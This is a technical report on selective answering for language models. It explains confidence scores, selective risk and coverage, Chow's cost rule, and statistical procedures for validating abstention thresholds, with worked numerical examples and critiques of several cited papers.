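# Validated confidence thresholds for selective answering under distribution shift

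## Selective answering: confidence, thresholds, coverage and risk

A selective answering system is a question-answering system that may decline to answer. For each question, it produces an answer and a numerical confidence score. It releases the answer only when the score reaches a threshold. Otherwise it abstains, for instance by replying "I don't know" or passing the question to a person. The operator accepts fewer answers in the hope of fewer mistakes among those released.

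Selective answering predates language models. Chow (1957) studied machines that read printed characters and allowed them to reject a character, with separate weights for errors, rejections and correct readings. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, adopted the name "selective classification" for this set-up, which others call "selective prediction" or "classification with a reject option". Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, applied it to modern neural networks. They left a trained network's answers unchanged and searched only for a threshold that would keep its error rate below a level the user chose.

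Operators still usually choose the threshold on labelled examples and then apply it to unlabelled questions. The rest of this report is about how well the error rate on the labelled examples predicts the error rate on the unlabelled questions, which requires a few definitions.

### Three rates, on ten answers

For each question *x*, the system produces an answer *f(x)* and a confidence score *s(x)*. It returns the answer when *s(x)* ≥ *τ*, where *τ* is the threshold. Changing *τ* can change whether the system returns *f(x)*, but not *f(x)* itself.

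Suppose the system faces *N* questions, answers *C* of them correctly and *E* of them wrongly, and abstains on the rest. **Coverage** is the share of all questions that it answers, (*C* + *E*)/*N*. **Selective risk** is the share of answered questions that it answers wrongly, *E*/(*C* + *E*). The **answered-and-wrong rate** is the share of all questions that it answers wrongly, *E*/*N*, which equals selective risk times coverage. If the system never answers, its coverage is zero and its selective risk is undefined, because *C* + *E* is zero.

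The table below lists ten invented answers from highest to lowest score. In each row, the last three columns give the rates when the threshold equals that row's score, so the system releases that answer and every answer above it.

| Answer | Score | Result | Coverage | Selective risk | Answered-and-wrong rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | right | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.95 | wrong | 20% | 50% | 10% |
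| 3 | 0.91 | right | 30% | 33% | 10% |
| 4 | 0.88 | right | 40% | 25% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.82 | right | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| 6 | 0.74 | right | 60% | 17% | 10% |
| 7 | 0.66 | wrong | 70% | 29% | 20% |
| 8 | 0.57 | right | 80% | 25% | 20% |
| 9 | 0.45 | wrong | 90% | 33% | 30% |
| 10 | 0.30 | wrong | 100% | 40% | 40% |

At a threshold of 0.57, the system answers eight of the ten questions and gets two wrong (answers 2 and 7), so coverage is 8/10, selective risk is 2/8 and the answered-and-wrong rate is 2/10. At 0.74, it answers six and gets one wrong, so coverage is 6/10, selective risk is 1/6 and the answered-and-wrong rate is 1/10. So far, raising the threshold has lowered both error rates.

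Selective risk does not keep falling as the threshold rises. Moving from 0.74 to 0.82 withdraws answer 6, which was right, and selective risk goes up from 17% to 20%. It reaches 50% at 0.95, where a confident mistake is one of the two remaining answers, and drops to zero only when that mistake is withdrawn too. In general, a higher threshold lowers selective risk only if the answers it withdraws have a higher error rate than the full set of answers the system was giving before. The answered-and-wrong rate can never rise with the threshold, because a stricter threshold can only remove mistakes, not add them. This rate can make a system look more reliable than it is. A system that answers one question in ten and gets half of those wrong has an answered-and-wrong rate of only 5%, even though half the answers people receive are wrong.

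### Where the scores come from

A language model writes in tokens, pieces of text about the size of a short word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, so the probabilities of an answer's tokens are already computed when the answer is generated. *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* (Cole, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) multiplies them to get the likelihood of the whole answer, while *CalibraRL* (2026), a training method for models that answer from supplied documents, takes their mean. For three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.36 and the mean is 0.73. The product shrinks as answers get longer. Both scores measure how probable the wording was, so when the same answer can be worded as "Paris" or "It is Paris", its probability is split between the two.

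Another way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for one. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) shows the model the question and its own full response and requests a confidence from 0 to 100. A variant called P(True) asks whether the proposed answer is true or false and uses the probability the model gives to the token "true". Stated scores cluster on a few values, a problem that *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) examines. If three hundred answers all score 95, no threshold can separate them. The paper's remedy is to use the probabilities the model assigns to the digits. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tests a version of this with ten confidence levels, each standing for the midpoint of a range. A model that puts probability 0.6 on level 9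 and 0.4 on level 8 gets a score of 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.85 = 0.91. Averaging in this way makes ties rare.

Measuring agreement between samples takes more computation but doesn't require access to the model's internals. Cole and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question with some randomness and used as the score the fraction that matched the answer the model gives without randomness. If seven match, the score is 0.7. They also tried a diversity score, which divides the number of distinct answers by the number of samples and subtracts the result from one. If the other three samples all differ from one another, there are four distinct answers and the diversity score is 0.6.

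Finally, a developer can train a separate predictor of correctness on questions with known answers. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, describe "correctness heads", small add-on networks that turn a model's internal representations into a confidence estimate. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, prove that, given unlimited data, two training methods learn a score that ranks inputs correctly by error risk.

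Access to the model often determines which confidence score to use. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) compares 27 scoring methods on medical consultations, and 16 of them work only with open models because they need the model's internal states. Studies also disagree about which kind of score is best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists earlier comparisons that variously favour stated confidence, token probabilities or sample agreement. It finds that changing the measurement method can change which signal looks better, even on identical answers.

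### Ranking and calibration

A score can be good in two senses. It *ranks* well if right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones. It is *calibrated* if every score equals the fraction of answers with that score that are right, so 80% of answers scored 0.8 are right.

Good ranking and good calibration do not guarantee each other. If a system gives every right answer a score of 0.30 and every wrong answer 0.20, the ranking is perfect and a threshold of 0.25 removes every mistake, but the scores are badly wrong as probabilities. A system that is right 60% of the time and gives every answer a score of 0.60 is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are useless for abstaining because any threshold releases either all of its answers or none.

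Real confidence scores can also rank answers almost equally well yet differ in how closely they match actual accuracy. Cole and colleagues tested likelihood and sample diversity as scores for PaLM, a Google language model, on trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset. Under either score, a randomly chosen right answer outscored a randomly chosen wrong one about 83% of the time (0.826 and 0.829). But the average gap between score and actual accuracy was 0.205 for likelihood and 0.080 for diversity. This difference hardly affected the share of questions the system could answer at 80% accuracy, which was 87.6% with one score and 88.1% with the other.

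A threshold uses only the order of the scores, so if every score in the ten-answer table is divided by ten, and the threshold too, the system releases exactly the same answers. Rabanser and Papernot point out that any recalibration that preserves order leaves selective accuracy unchanged at each level of coverage. They tested temperature scaling, a popular correction with one adjustable number, on CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small images in a hundred classes. It consistently improved calibration but left selective performance largely unchanged, though it can reorder a few answers. Averaging five separately trained networks, which does reorder answers, helped most.

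Calibration is useful when someone wants to interpret the threshold as a probability without first measuring error rates on labelled data. The oldest rule for setting a threshold requires this interpretation.

### Chow's cost rule

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) points, for some *t* between 0 and 1. If the answer has probability *p* of being right, answering earns on average

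*p* − (1 − *p*) · *t*/(1 − *t*).

Answering has a higher expected score than abstaining, which scores zero, exactly when *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*. The *pt* terms cancel, leaving *p* > *t*, so the model should answer only when its probability of being right exceeds *t*. A penalty of 1 corresponds to *t* = 0.5, a penalty of 3 to *t* = 0.75 and a penalty of 9 to *t* = 0.9.

The points system is a modern version of Chow's rule. In the usual version, an error carries a loss of 1 and a rejection a loss of *c*, and the best policy is to answer only if the probability of being right exceeds 1 − *c*. With *c* = 0.2, the threshold is 0.8. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule depends only on whether the probability exceeds the threshold, so 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. The score therefore has to be accurate at the threshold,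 but elsewhere it only has to fall on the correct side.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed stating the penalty for wrong answers in the instructions of language-model tests. (They mistakenly give the penalty for *t* = 0.75 as 2; their formula gives 3.) Plain right-or-wrong marking is the case *t* = 0, where guessing always raises the expected score, and nine of the ten well-known benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". Developers use the same arithmetic in training. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes earlier systems whose training reward includes a fixed penalty for wrong answers, and objects that each penalty sets a single confidence threshold, so changing the trade-off requires training a new model.

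Chow's rule applies to each answer separately. Many operators instead want the highest coverage they can get while keeping selective risk at or below a target *α*. This condition limits an average, so it can allow answers that Chow's rule would reject.

Suppose a system has a 2% chance of error on each of 800 questions and a 15% chance on each of another 200. Answering all 1,000 produces 16 + 30 = 46 errors on average, a selective risk of 4.6%, which meets an operator's target of 5%. But under the cost rule with *t* = 0.95, where a correct answer earns 1 point and a mistake loses 19, answering the 200 harder questions lowers the expected score. Answering only the easy ones earns 784 − 16 × 19 = 480 points, while answering all of them earns 954 − 46 × 19 = 80. The total is still positive, so a positive average does not show that every question was worth answering. *Can Language Models Learn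 When to Abstain?* (2026) shows that, with the points rescaled, the average score per question equals coverage × (1 − selective risk − *t*). This is above zero whenever the answered questions as a group have an accuracy above *t*, even if some of them have a lower chance of being answered correctly.

Franc and colleagues proved that, when the true probabilities are known, both aims lead to a cut-off on each question's error probability. Under the cost rule, the costs alone determine the cut-off. Under a target for the average, the cut-off is *α* + *b*, where *b* is zero or more and depends on how far the easy questions keep the average error below *α*. Calculating *b* requires knowing the whole distribution of questions. If the mix in the example changed to 200 easy and 200 hard questions, answering everything would give 34 errors in 400, or 8.5%, although no question would have become harder.

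### The risk–coverage curve

An operator who has not settled on a target can look at all thresholds at once. Lowering the threshold from the top score to the bottom and plotting selective risk against coverage gives the **risk–coverage curve**. The fourth and fifth columns of the ten-answer table list the ten points of such a curve. With *N* examples, coverage moves in steps of 1/*N* if no scores are tied (*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, 2026), and in larger steps where there are ties.

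Ranking every right answer ahead of every wrong one gives the best possible curve for a given set of answers. Six of the ten answers in the table are right, so a perfect order would have zero selective risk up to 60% coverage, rising to 40% at full coverage. The actual scores give a selective risk of 17% at 60% coverage and 25% at 80%. No order could improve on the 25%, because any eight of these answers must include at least two wrong ones.

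Curves also show how much the choice of confidence score matters when the model and its answers stay the same. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared the average token log-probability with a self-check, in which the model assesses its own answer, on the science questions of ARC-Challenge. For the Qwen-7B model, switching to the self-check reduced selective risk at 80% coverage from 36.9% to 27.1% and raised coverage at 10% selective risk from under 1% to 46%. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, selective risk at 80% coverage was 37.5% with the sum of the log-probabilities, 39.5% with the self-check and 44.4% with the average.

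### Independent draws from one distribution

All of these figures describe questions whose answers have already been marked, but an operator cares about future questions. The theory assumes that both come, along with their correct answers, from the same fixed random process, called a distribution. Coverage and selective risk then have true values under that distribution, which can be estimated from the marked examples.

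The standard assumption is that the examples are *independent draws from one distribution* (i.i.d., "independent and identically distributed"). "One distribution" means that the same process generates every question, including those that arrive after deployment. "Independent" means that, once the process is known, seeing one example gives no further information about the next. A thousand questions about the same ten documents violate independence, because misreading one document can make about a hundred answers wrong. Questions from one hospital followed by questions from another violate the one-distribution condition, and any such violation is called distribution shift.

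Even when the assumption holds, estimates from small samples are imprecise. At the threshold of 0.74, the ten-answer table shows one mistake in six answers. A system with a true selective risk of 40% would make at most one mistake in six answers about 23% of the time.

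## How a confidence threshold is validated

An operator who sees one mistake in six answers can conclude with 95% confidence only that the selective risk is below 58%, because a system with that risk would make at most one mistake in six answers about 5% of the time. Validating a threshold means collecting enough answered examples to bring this upper limit down to the target risk *α*.

### One threshold, fixed in advance

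Suppose the operator picks a threshold before looking at the validation labels. Of the validation examples, *n* score at or above it, and the system gets *E* of those wrong. If the examples are independent draws from one distribution, each answered example is wrong with the same probability, the true selective risk, so *E* follows a binomial distribution. If that risk were exactly *α*, the chance of seeing at most *E* errors would be

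*p* = Σ C(*n*, *i*) *α*ⁱ (1 − *α*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = 0 to *E*,

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* answers are wrong. The operator accepts the threshold if *p* is at most *δ*, the failure probability. If the true risk is above *α*, so few errors are even less likely, so a threshold that misses the target passes with probability at most *δ*.

The same test can produce an upper bound on the risk. The Clopper–Pearson bound, published in 1934, is the error rate at which the chance of seeing at most *E* errors is exactly *δ*. Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Available Guardrails* that this bound is at or below *α* exactly when *p* ≤ *δ*, so the operator can compute either the bound or *p* and reach the same decision.

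With no errors, the formula reduces to (1 − *α*)ⁿ. For *α* = 0.10 and *δ* = 0.05, a threshold with no errors needs at least 29 answered examples to pass, since 0.9²⁸ is 0.052 and 0.9²⁹ is 0.047. With one error it needs at least 46, and with two at least 61.

Bounds simpler than the binomial one need more data. Hoeffding's inequality, a general result about averages, adds √(ln(1/*δ*)/(2*n*)) to the observed error rate. With no errors, it takes 150 answers to bring this bound down to 0.10. Geifman and El-Yaniv chose the binomial bound for this reason, calling it the tightest possible in this setting.

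### Searching for a threshold

Operators usually test several thresholds to find the lowest one that passes, because it answers the most questions. But any threshold that misses the target can pass by luck, and testing more of them creates more chances for a false pass. The tutorial *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the chance of at least one false pass in *N* independent tests of bad thresholds as 1 − (1 − *δ*)ᴺ, where *δ* is the chance of a false pass in each test. For 20 tests with *δ* = 5%, this is 64%. Neighbouring thresholds share most of their validation examples, so their tests are not independent and the real figure is usually lower, but it can still be far above *δ*.

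Some operators skip the test and take the lowest threshold whose observed error rate meets the target. Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, measured the consequences for models that choose among options supplied by the caller. Each of his 190 evaluations drew thousands of calibration sets and counted how often the chosen threshold missed its promised accuracy. Thresholds chosen from the observed rate alone missed too often in 147 evaluations, while those chosen by Learn then Test, a procedure explained below, did so in none. The observed rate alone is unreliable because it falls below the target almost half the time when the true risk at a threshold is slightly above the target.

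### The 2017 binary search

Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm, Selection with Guaranteed Risk, limits the number of tests and makes each one stricter. It works as follows:

1. Sort the *m* validation examples by confidence score, and set the number of tests *k* to log₂ *m*, rounded up. For 5,000 examples, *k* is 13.
2. Use the score of the middle example as the threshold.
3. Compute the binomial upper bound on selective risk at that threshold, with *δ*/*k* in place of *δ*.
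4. If the bound is below the target, continue in the lower half of the scores, where thresholds answer more questions. Otherwise continue in the upper half.
5. Repeat from step 2 on the remaining scores until all *k* tests are done, then return the last threshold and its bound.

Dividing *δ* by *k* works because the chance that at least one of the *k* bounds is wrong is at most the sum of their separate chances, and *k* × *δ*/*k* = *δ*. It also requires more data. With *α* = 0.10, *δ* = 0.05 and 13 tests, validating a threshold takes 53 error-free answers instead of the 29 needed for a single test.

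If the last threshold tested failed, the returned bound is above the target. The operator can then go back to the last threshold that passed, because the guarantee covers all *k* bounds at once.

The published proof sketch has a gap because it treats the *k* thresholds as fixed in advance, when they are scores from the validation set and the labels determine which one the search tries next. If the list of thresholds is fixed in advance and selective risk never rises with the threshold, the search's dependence on the labels is harmless. After wrongly rejecting a good threshold, the search moves to stricter ones, which are also good, so the first false pass can happen only on the path that correct decisions would have followed, which has at most *k* thresholds. But selective risk can rise with the threshold, as the ten-answer table showed, and then the search has more possible paths than the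 division by *k* accounts for.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the algorithm on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. They used about 5,000 images to choose thresholds and another 5,000 to check them, with *δ* = 0.001. With a 1% error target, the system answered 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. Test error also stayed below each of the five other targets, which ranged from 2% to 6%.

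The bounds reported with these results, however, are too tight for the stated method. For the 1% target, the validation half had an error rate of 0.79% at 78.2% coverage, or about 31 errors in 3,910 answers. The binomial formula with *δ*/13 gives an upper bound of about 1.5%, while the paper reports 0.99%. Error rates on that test set did stay within their targets, but the evidence for a 99.9% guarantee at the 1% target is weaker than the table suggests. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) applies the same algorithm to identifying molecules from mass spectra.

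### Testing in a fixed order

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats every candidate threshold as a separate hypothesis to test. It describes fixed-sequence testing, which can test many thresholds without dividing *δ* among them. The operator lists the thresholds in order before seeing the validation data, usually from strictest to most lenient. The operator then tests each in turn at the full *δ*, stops at the first failure, and uses the last threshold that passed.

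This needs no correction because the procedure can return a threshold whose true risk is above *α* only if the first such threshold in the list passes. It reaches later thresholds only after that one passes. The list and the population determine which threshold that is, independently of the validation sample, so its chance of passing is at most *δ*, however many thresholds follow. This holds for any order and doesn't require risk to fall steadily as the threshold rises, although a bad order may stop the procedure early.

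The invented data below show how much the choice of procedure matters. The target risk is 10% and *δ* is 0.05. The last column gives *p*, the chance of so few errors if the true risk were 10%.

| Threshold | Answered | Wrong | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 40 | 0 | 0.015 |
| 0.90 | 80 | 3 | 0.035 |
| 0.85 | 120 | 7 | 0.078 |
| 0.80 | 200 | 11 | 0.017 |

Fixed-sequence testing accepts the thresholds 0.95 and 0.90, stops when 0.85 fails, and returns 0.90. An uncorrected scan returns 0.80, the lowest threshold with *p* below 0.05. The Bonferroni correction divides *δ* by the number of thresholds on the list, so it requires *p* ≤ 0.0125 and accepts none of them.

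If there were ten errors at 0.80 instead of eleven, *p* would be 0.008 and Bonferroni would accept that threshold, which fixed-sequence testing never reaches. So neither method always lets the model answer more questions, though Angelopoulos and colleagues report large gains from the fixed order in their experiments.

The first threshold tested needs to be chosen carefully, because the strictest thresholds answer very few validation examples. In this example, a first threshold that answers 28 or fewer cannot pass, and its failure ends the whole procedure. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) uses *δ* = 0.10 and scans downward through a grid of 200 thresholds, admitting any that answers at least 20 validation examples. For a 10% target at that *δ*, even the exact binomial test needs 22 error-free answers, and the paper's Hoeffding version needs 150. A scan that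 begins with only 20 answers therefore fails immediately, even if all 20 are correct.

Priye and colleagues avoid this by choosing the starting threshold on separate planning data. Angelopoulos and colleagues also allow several starting points and divide *δ* among them.

### COIN: a version for question answering

*COIN* (Wang, Duan et al., 2026) applies the Clopper–Pearson bound to answers from language models. Its score measures uncertainty, so a low value means high confidence. Expressed in terms of confidence, its formula selects the lowest threshold where the upper bound is at or below *α* at that threshold and at every stricter one. According to the paper, this requirement removes the need for a multiple-testing correction.

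The claim is right for a list of thresholds fixed beforehand, because the rule is then fixed-sequence testing, starting from the strictest threshold. On the invented data, the rule returns a threshold of 0.90. The paper justifies the rule by the tendency of risk to fall as the threshold gets stricter, but the proof relies on stopping at the first failure and doesn't need that tendency.

Elsewhere, the paper describes the selection more loosely, as taking the most lenient threshold whose bound meets the target. That rule would return 0.80, but it scans the thresholds without correction. The formula also cannot apply literally to every threshold, because the strictest thresholds leave too few answered examples to pass, so an implementation has to specify where the list begins.

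In experiments, COIN kept the average error below the target on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, and on TriviaQA. With a 15% target and half of the data used for calibration, Qwen2.5-14B's average selective risk on test data was 14.2% on CommonsenseQA and 12.6% on TriviaQA. Using only a tenth of the data for calibration lowered the risk to 13.1% and 10.2%, because smaller samples give looser bounds and therefore stricter thresholds.

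These results are averages over 100 random splits, but the method guarantees that no more than 5% of validation sets lead to a threshold that misses the target. The average can be below the target even if many individual thresholds miss it, so the results do not test that guarantee directly.

### When scanning every threshold fails

The damage from an uncorrected scan can be calculated exactly in a small example. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) examined an earlier rule, linear expectation constraints. The rule tries every score in the validation set as a threshold, accepts those for which (errors + 1)/answers is at most *α*, and keeps the most lenient. According to its published theorem, selective risk would stay at or below *α* on average over validation sets.

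In their example, the system correctly answers the 10% of questions it is most confident about, but gets the next 10% wrong, the next 40% right and the last 40% wrong. True selective risk is therefore zero at 10% coverage, 50% at 20% coverage, 17% at 60% coverage and 50% at full coverage. The target risk is 20%, and the validation set has 25 examples.

Wang, Ye and colleagues enumerated all 3,276 ways to divide 25 examples among the four bands and weighted each by its probability. On average, the rule answers 26.0% of new questions and gets 20.8% of those wrong. By chance, some validation sets contain too few wrong answers, and the scan tends to select thresholds that look more accurate as a result.

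The excess is less than one percentage point, but it refutes the theorem because it was calculated exactly for independent draws. The counterexample does not show that the rule usually fails. Across 60 combinations of benchmark, model and target, the rule's error rate on test data exceeded the target in 21, and the excess was larger than the variation between random splits in only four of those. The counterexample also does not directly apply to Clopper–Pearson bounds, which allow a larger margin for sampling error, though an uncorrected scan with those bounds also favors thresholds that did well by chance.

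Wang, Ye and colleagues proposed a corrected rule that starts from a threshold already known to be safe and expands only a limited distance from it. Learn then Test answered more questions than the better of the rule's two versions in 51 of the 60 combinations. A scan with a Bayesian bound decided more cases on average than Learn then Test in 128 of Brom's 190 evaluations and fewer in none, but the scan has no comparable guarantee.

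### What the guarantee says

A correctly validated threshold comes with this guarantee: *with probability at least 1 − δ over the random draw of the validation set, the procedure returns either no threshold, or one whose selective risk on new questions from the same distribution is at most α.*

The probability *δ* refers to the random draw of the validation set. If a hundred teams each drew their own validation set and ran the same procedure with *δ* = 0.05, on average at most five would get a threshold that misses the target. Once a team has drawn its set, its threshold either meets the target or doesn't, and that doesn't change afterward, so a *δ* of 5% does not mean that the system misses its target on 5% of days.

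Selective risk here means the long-run error rate at the chosen threshold, so a particular batch of answers can have a higher error rate. If the true risk is exactly 10%, a batch of 100 answers contains more than ten errors about 42% of the time.

The 95% guarantee covers all tests, including those that return no threshold, so the share of passing thresholds that are good can be below 95%. Suppose an operator tests one threshold on each of a hundred systems, and all of them have a true risk just above the target. About five will pass, and all of those will be bad. The guarantee still holds because the other 95 or so tests correctly return no threshold.

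According to Priye and colleagues, the operator must fix the score, any division into groups, the order of the thresholds, and the distribution the sample comes from before drawing the validation sample. If the operator adjusts the score after a failed result and tests again on the same examples, the stated *δ* no longer holds.

The meaning of the guarantee also depends on which error rate it limits. *Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses Learn then Test to decide when a model should decline a programming task. Its risk measure counts a declined task as zero, so it resembles the share of all tasks that the model answers wrongly. That share can be low even when many of the accepted tasks fail.

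### Guarantees on average, and one name for several procedures

Other procedures guarantee only that risk meets the target on average over validation sets. Suppose a procedure produces a threshold with 2% selective risk from half of all validation sets and one with 18% from the other half, with equal coverage. The average is 10%, so the procedure meets a 10% target. But an operator has only one validation set, and so has a 50% chance of getting the threshold with 18% risk.

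Conformal risk control is the best-known method that provides an average guarantee. Its standard version requires a loss that moves in only one direction as the threshold changes. Selective risk does not meet this condition because it can rise or fall as the threshold is lowered.

Researchers have responded in different ways:

- *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) settles for a guarantee that holds only in the limit of a very large validation set.
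- *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) proves that, for a finite list of thresholds, the average risk can exceed the target by an amount that grows with the logarithm of the list's length and shrinks as the validation set grows.
- *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) proves that, for general losses, the excess shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of validation examples, and treats selective classification as a special case.

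The name "conformal risk control" is also used for other procedures. Kotte uses it for fixed-sequence testing with a 1 − *δ* guarantee. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) uses it for a method with two thresholds, one to decide which questions to answer and another to decide how many candidate answers to return. An operator therefore cannot tell what a procedure guarantees from the name alone, and needs a description such as "fixed-sequence testing with binomial bounds" or "calibration of average risk".

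### How many answered examples it takes

The 29 examples in the zero-error calculation are a bare minimum. A system with a true selective risk of 5%, half the target, would answer all 29 correctly only 23% of the time, so it would usually fail validation even though it meets the target.

Priye and colleagues calculated in advance how likely a system is to pass the test. The binomial formula determines how many errors the test allows for a given number of answers, and the system's true risk determines how likely it is to stay within that limit. With *α* = 0.10 and *δ* = 0.05, a system with a true risk of 5% needs 179 answered examples for an 80% chance of passing. The test then allows up to 11 errors, and the system makes about nine on average.

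Only answered questions count toward the required sample, so the labelled set must be larger. If the model answers only one question in five at the threshold, getting 179 answers takes about 895 labelled questions.

An operator may also want a separate guarantee for each of several groups, such as the different tools an agent can call, with a 95% probability that all the guarantees hold at once. To do this, Priye and colleagues divide *δ* by the number of groups. For the same 80% chance in each group, five groups then need 287 answered examples each, fifty need 450 and five hundred need 600. The number per group rises slowly, but the total rises much faster, reaching 22,500 for fifty groups.

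Validation takes far more data when the true risk is close to the 10% limit. If the true risk in each of the fifty groups is 9% instead of 5%, each group needs 13,407 answered examples, or about 670,000 in total. This is mostly because of the narrow margin, since even a single group with a true risk of 9% would need more than 5,000 by a normal approximation. Improving the system, or choosing a stricter threshold with a lower error rate, may therefore be cheaper than collecting more labels.

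Dividing *δ* unequally among groups helps when some are closer to passing than others. The guarantee still holds as long as the shares add up to no more than *δ* and the operator fixes them in advance. In Priye and colleagues' simulations, unequal division raised coverage by 3.8 percentage points on average when the error rates were known, and by 1.1 points when the shares were estimated from one noisy planning sample.

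### The least a system must abstain

More data cannot rescue a target that the system's answers make impossible at the desired coverage. Let *μ* be the error rate when the system answers everything, and suppose *μ* is above *α*. If the system answers a share *c* of the questions and meets the target, its released mistakes make up at most *αc* of all questions. The remaining mistakes must be among the questions it declines, which make up 1 − *c*. Therefore

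*μ* ≤ *αc* + (1 − *c*).

Solving for *c* gives a coverage of at most (1 − *μ*)/(1 − *α*), so the system must abstain on at least

(*μ* − *α*)/(1 − *α*)

of all questions. In the ten-answer table, *μ* is 40%. A target of 25% requires abstaining on at least 0.15/0.75 = 20% of the questions, and the table reaches that target at exactly 80% coverage. A target of 10% would require abstaining on at least a third.

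Kotte calculated this minimum for language models on several tasks with a 10% target. On CoNLL-2003, where the task is to find the names of people, places and organisations in news text, a model with 72 billion parameters had an average loss of 0.24 and must abstain on at least 15.6% of inputs. A model with 3 billion parameters had an average loss of 0.42 and must abstain on at least 35.6%. The loss on this task allows partial credit, but the formula holds for any average loss between 0 and 1. On NQ Open, a set of factual questions, the average error rate across five models was 80.4%, so the minimum is 78.2%.

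A system reaches the minimum only if every answer it withholds is wrong, but systems using real confidence scores also withhold some correct answers. If the score is unrelated to correctness, selective risk stays at the overall error rate *μ* for every threshold, and the system can meet a target below *μ* only by answering nothing.

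## What a validated threshold says about a single answer

If a threshold has been validated at a 10% target risk, then in the long run no more than 10% of the answers scoring at or above it are wrong, unless the validation set was one of the unlucky ones that *δ* allows for. This limit applies to all those answers taken together, so a user who receives one of them can't conclude that it is at least 90% likely to be right. Single answers, and whole kinds of answer, can be much less reliable than the average.

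### How a good average can hide bad answers

Suppose 80% of the answers a system releases score 0.99 and are wrong 1% of the time, while the other 20% score 0.80 and are wrong 30% of the time. The selective risk is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 30% = 6.8%, so with enough validation data a threshold of 0.80 passes validation at a 10% risk target. But an answer that scores 0.80 has a 30% chance of being wrong, three times the target, and such answers account for 88% of the mistakes.

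Answers near the threshold will often be less reliable than the target requires, because operators usually look for the lowest threshold that passes validation. At that threshold, the very reliable answers offset the unreliable ones on average.

Here, at least, the problem is visible in the score. Anyone who sees the 0.80 can check how often validation answers with that score were wrong. The operator can also raise the threshold to 0.99, which cuts selective risk to 1% but withholds a fifth of the answers.

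In other cases the score does not help. Suppose a company's help desk uses a system that gives every released answer a score of 0.942. Nine in ten of these answers concern rules that have been stable for years, and 2% of those answers are wrong. The rest concern rules that changed recently, and 40% of those answers are wrong. The selective risk is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 40% = 5.8%, which again meets a 10% target. No threshold can separate the two groups, because every answer has the same score. Recalibration cannot help either, because the score already matches the share of answers that are right, 94.2%.

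The average partly limits the error rate within a group of answers. A group that makes up a share *q* of the released answers cannot contain more mistakes than there are in total, so its error rate is at most *α*/*q*. With a 10% target, a group containing half of the answers can be wrong up to 20% of the time, and a group containing a fifth of them up to 50%. In a group containing a tenth or less, every answer could be wrong.

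### The probability that one answer is right

When a question has one correct answer, a particular reply is either right or wrong, so the probability that it is right, given the exact question and reply, is either 0 or 1. For example, "Sydney" is always a wrong answer to "What is the capital of Australia?" A probability between 0 and 1 reflects incomplete information about the case.

Three people looking at the same help-desk answer can correctly give different probabilities that it is wrong, because they have different information. Someone who knows only that the system released it should say 5.8%. Someone who knows that the question concerns a recently changed rule should say 40%. The third person has looked up the rule and knows whether the answer is right. The conclusion "at least 90% likely to be right" is therefore reasonable for someone who picks a released answer at random and knows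 nothing else about it. But users know what they asked, and that can change the probability.

Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing among these probabilities the **reference-class problem**. A single answer belongs to many classes, such as all released answers, answers about changed rules, and answers about changes to parental leave, and each class has its own error rate. A narrower class usually resembles the case at hand more closely but contains fewer labelled examples, and the narrowest, the user's exact question, may have none. Of 1,000 validation answers at the help desk, about 100 would concern changed rules and perhaps four would concern parental leave. Even if all four were right, the 95% upper bound on the error rate for that class would be 53%.

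So the probability that a single answer is correct has no definite value until someone specifies what information it is based on. Adding information makes this probability more relevant to the user but harder to estimate.

### Why a guarantee for every input is impossible without assumptions

Could a better method avoid this trade-off and guarantee reliability for each question separately? The main theorems on this concern **prediction sets**, which are sets of candidate answers meant to contain the right one with probability at least 1 − *α*. (Researchers call this probability "coverage", but it is unrelated to the share of questions answered.) Conformal prediction, the standard technique, achieves this coverage on average over inputs for any distribution.

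A guarantee that holds on average can fail for a subgroup, whether it applies to predicted ranges or to thresholds. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who gives each patient a range for how much a drug will lower their blood pressure. The ranges can be correct for 95% of patients overall but for none of the patients under 25, if they are correct for more than 95% of older patients.

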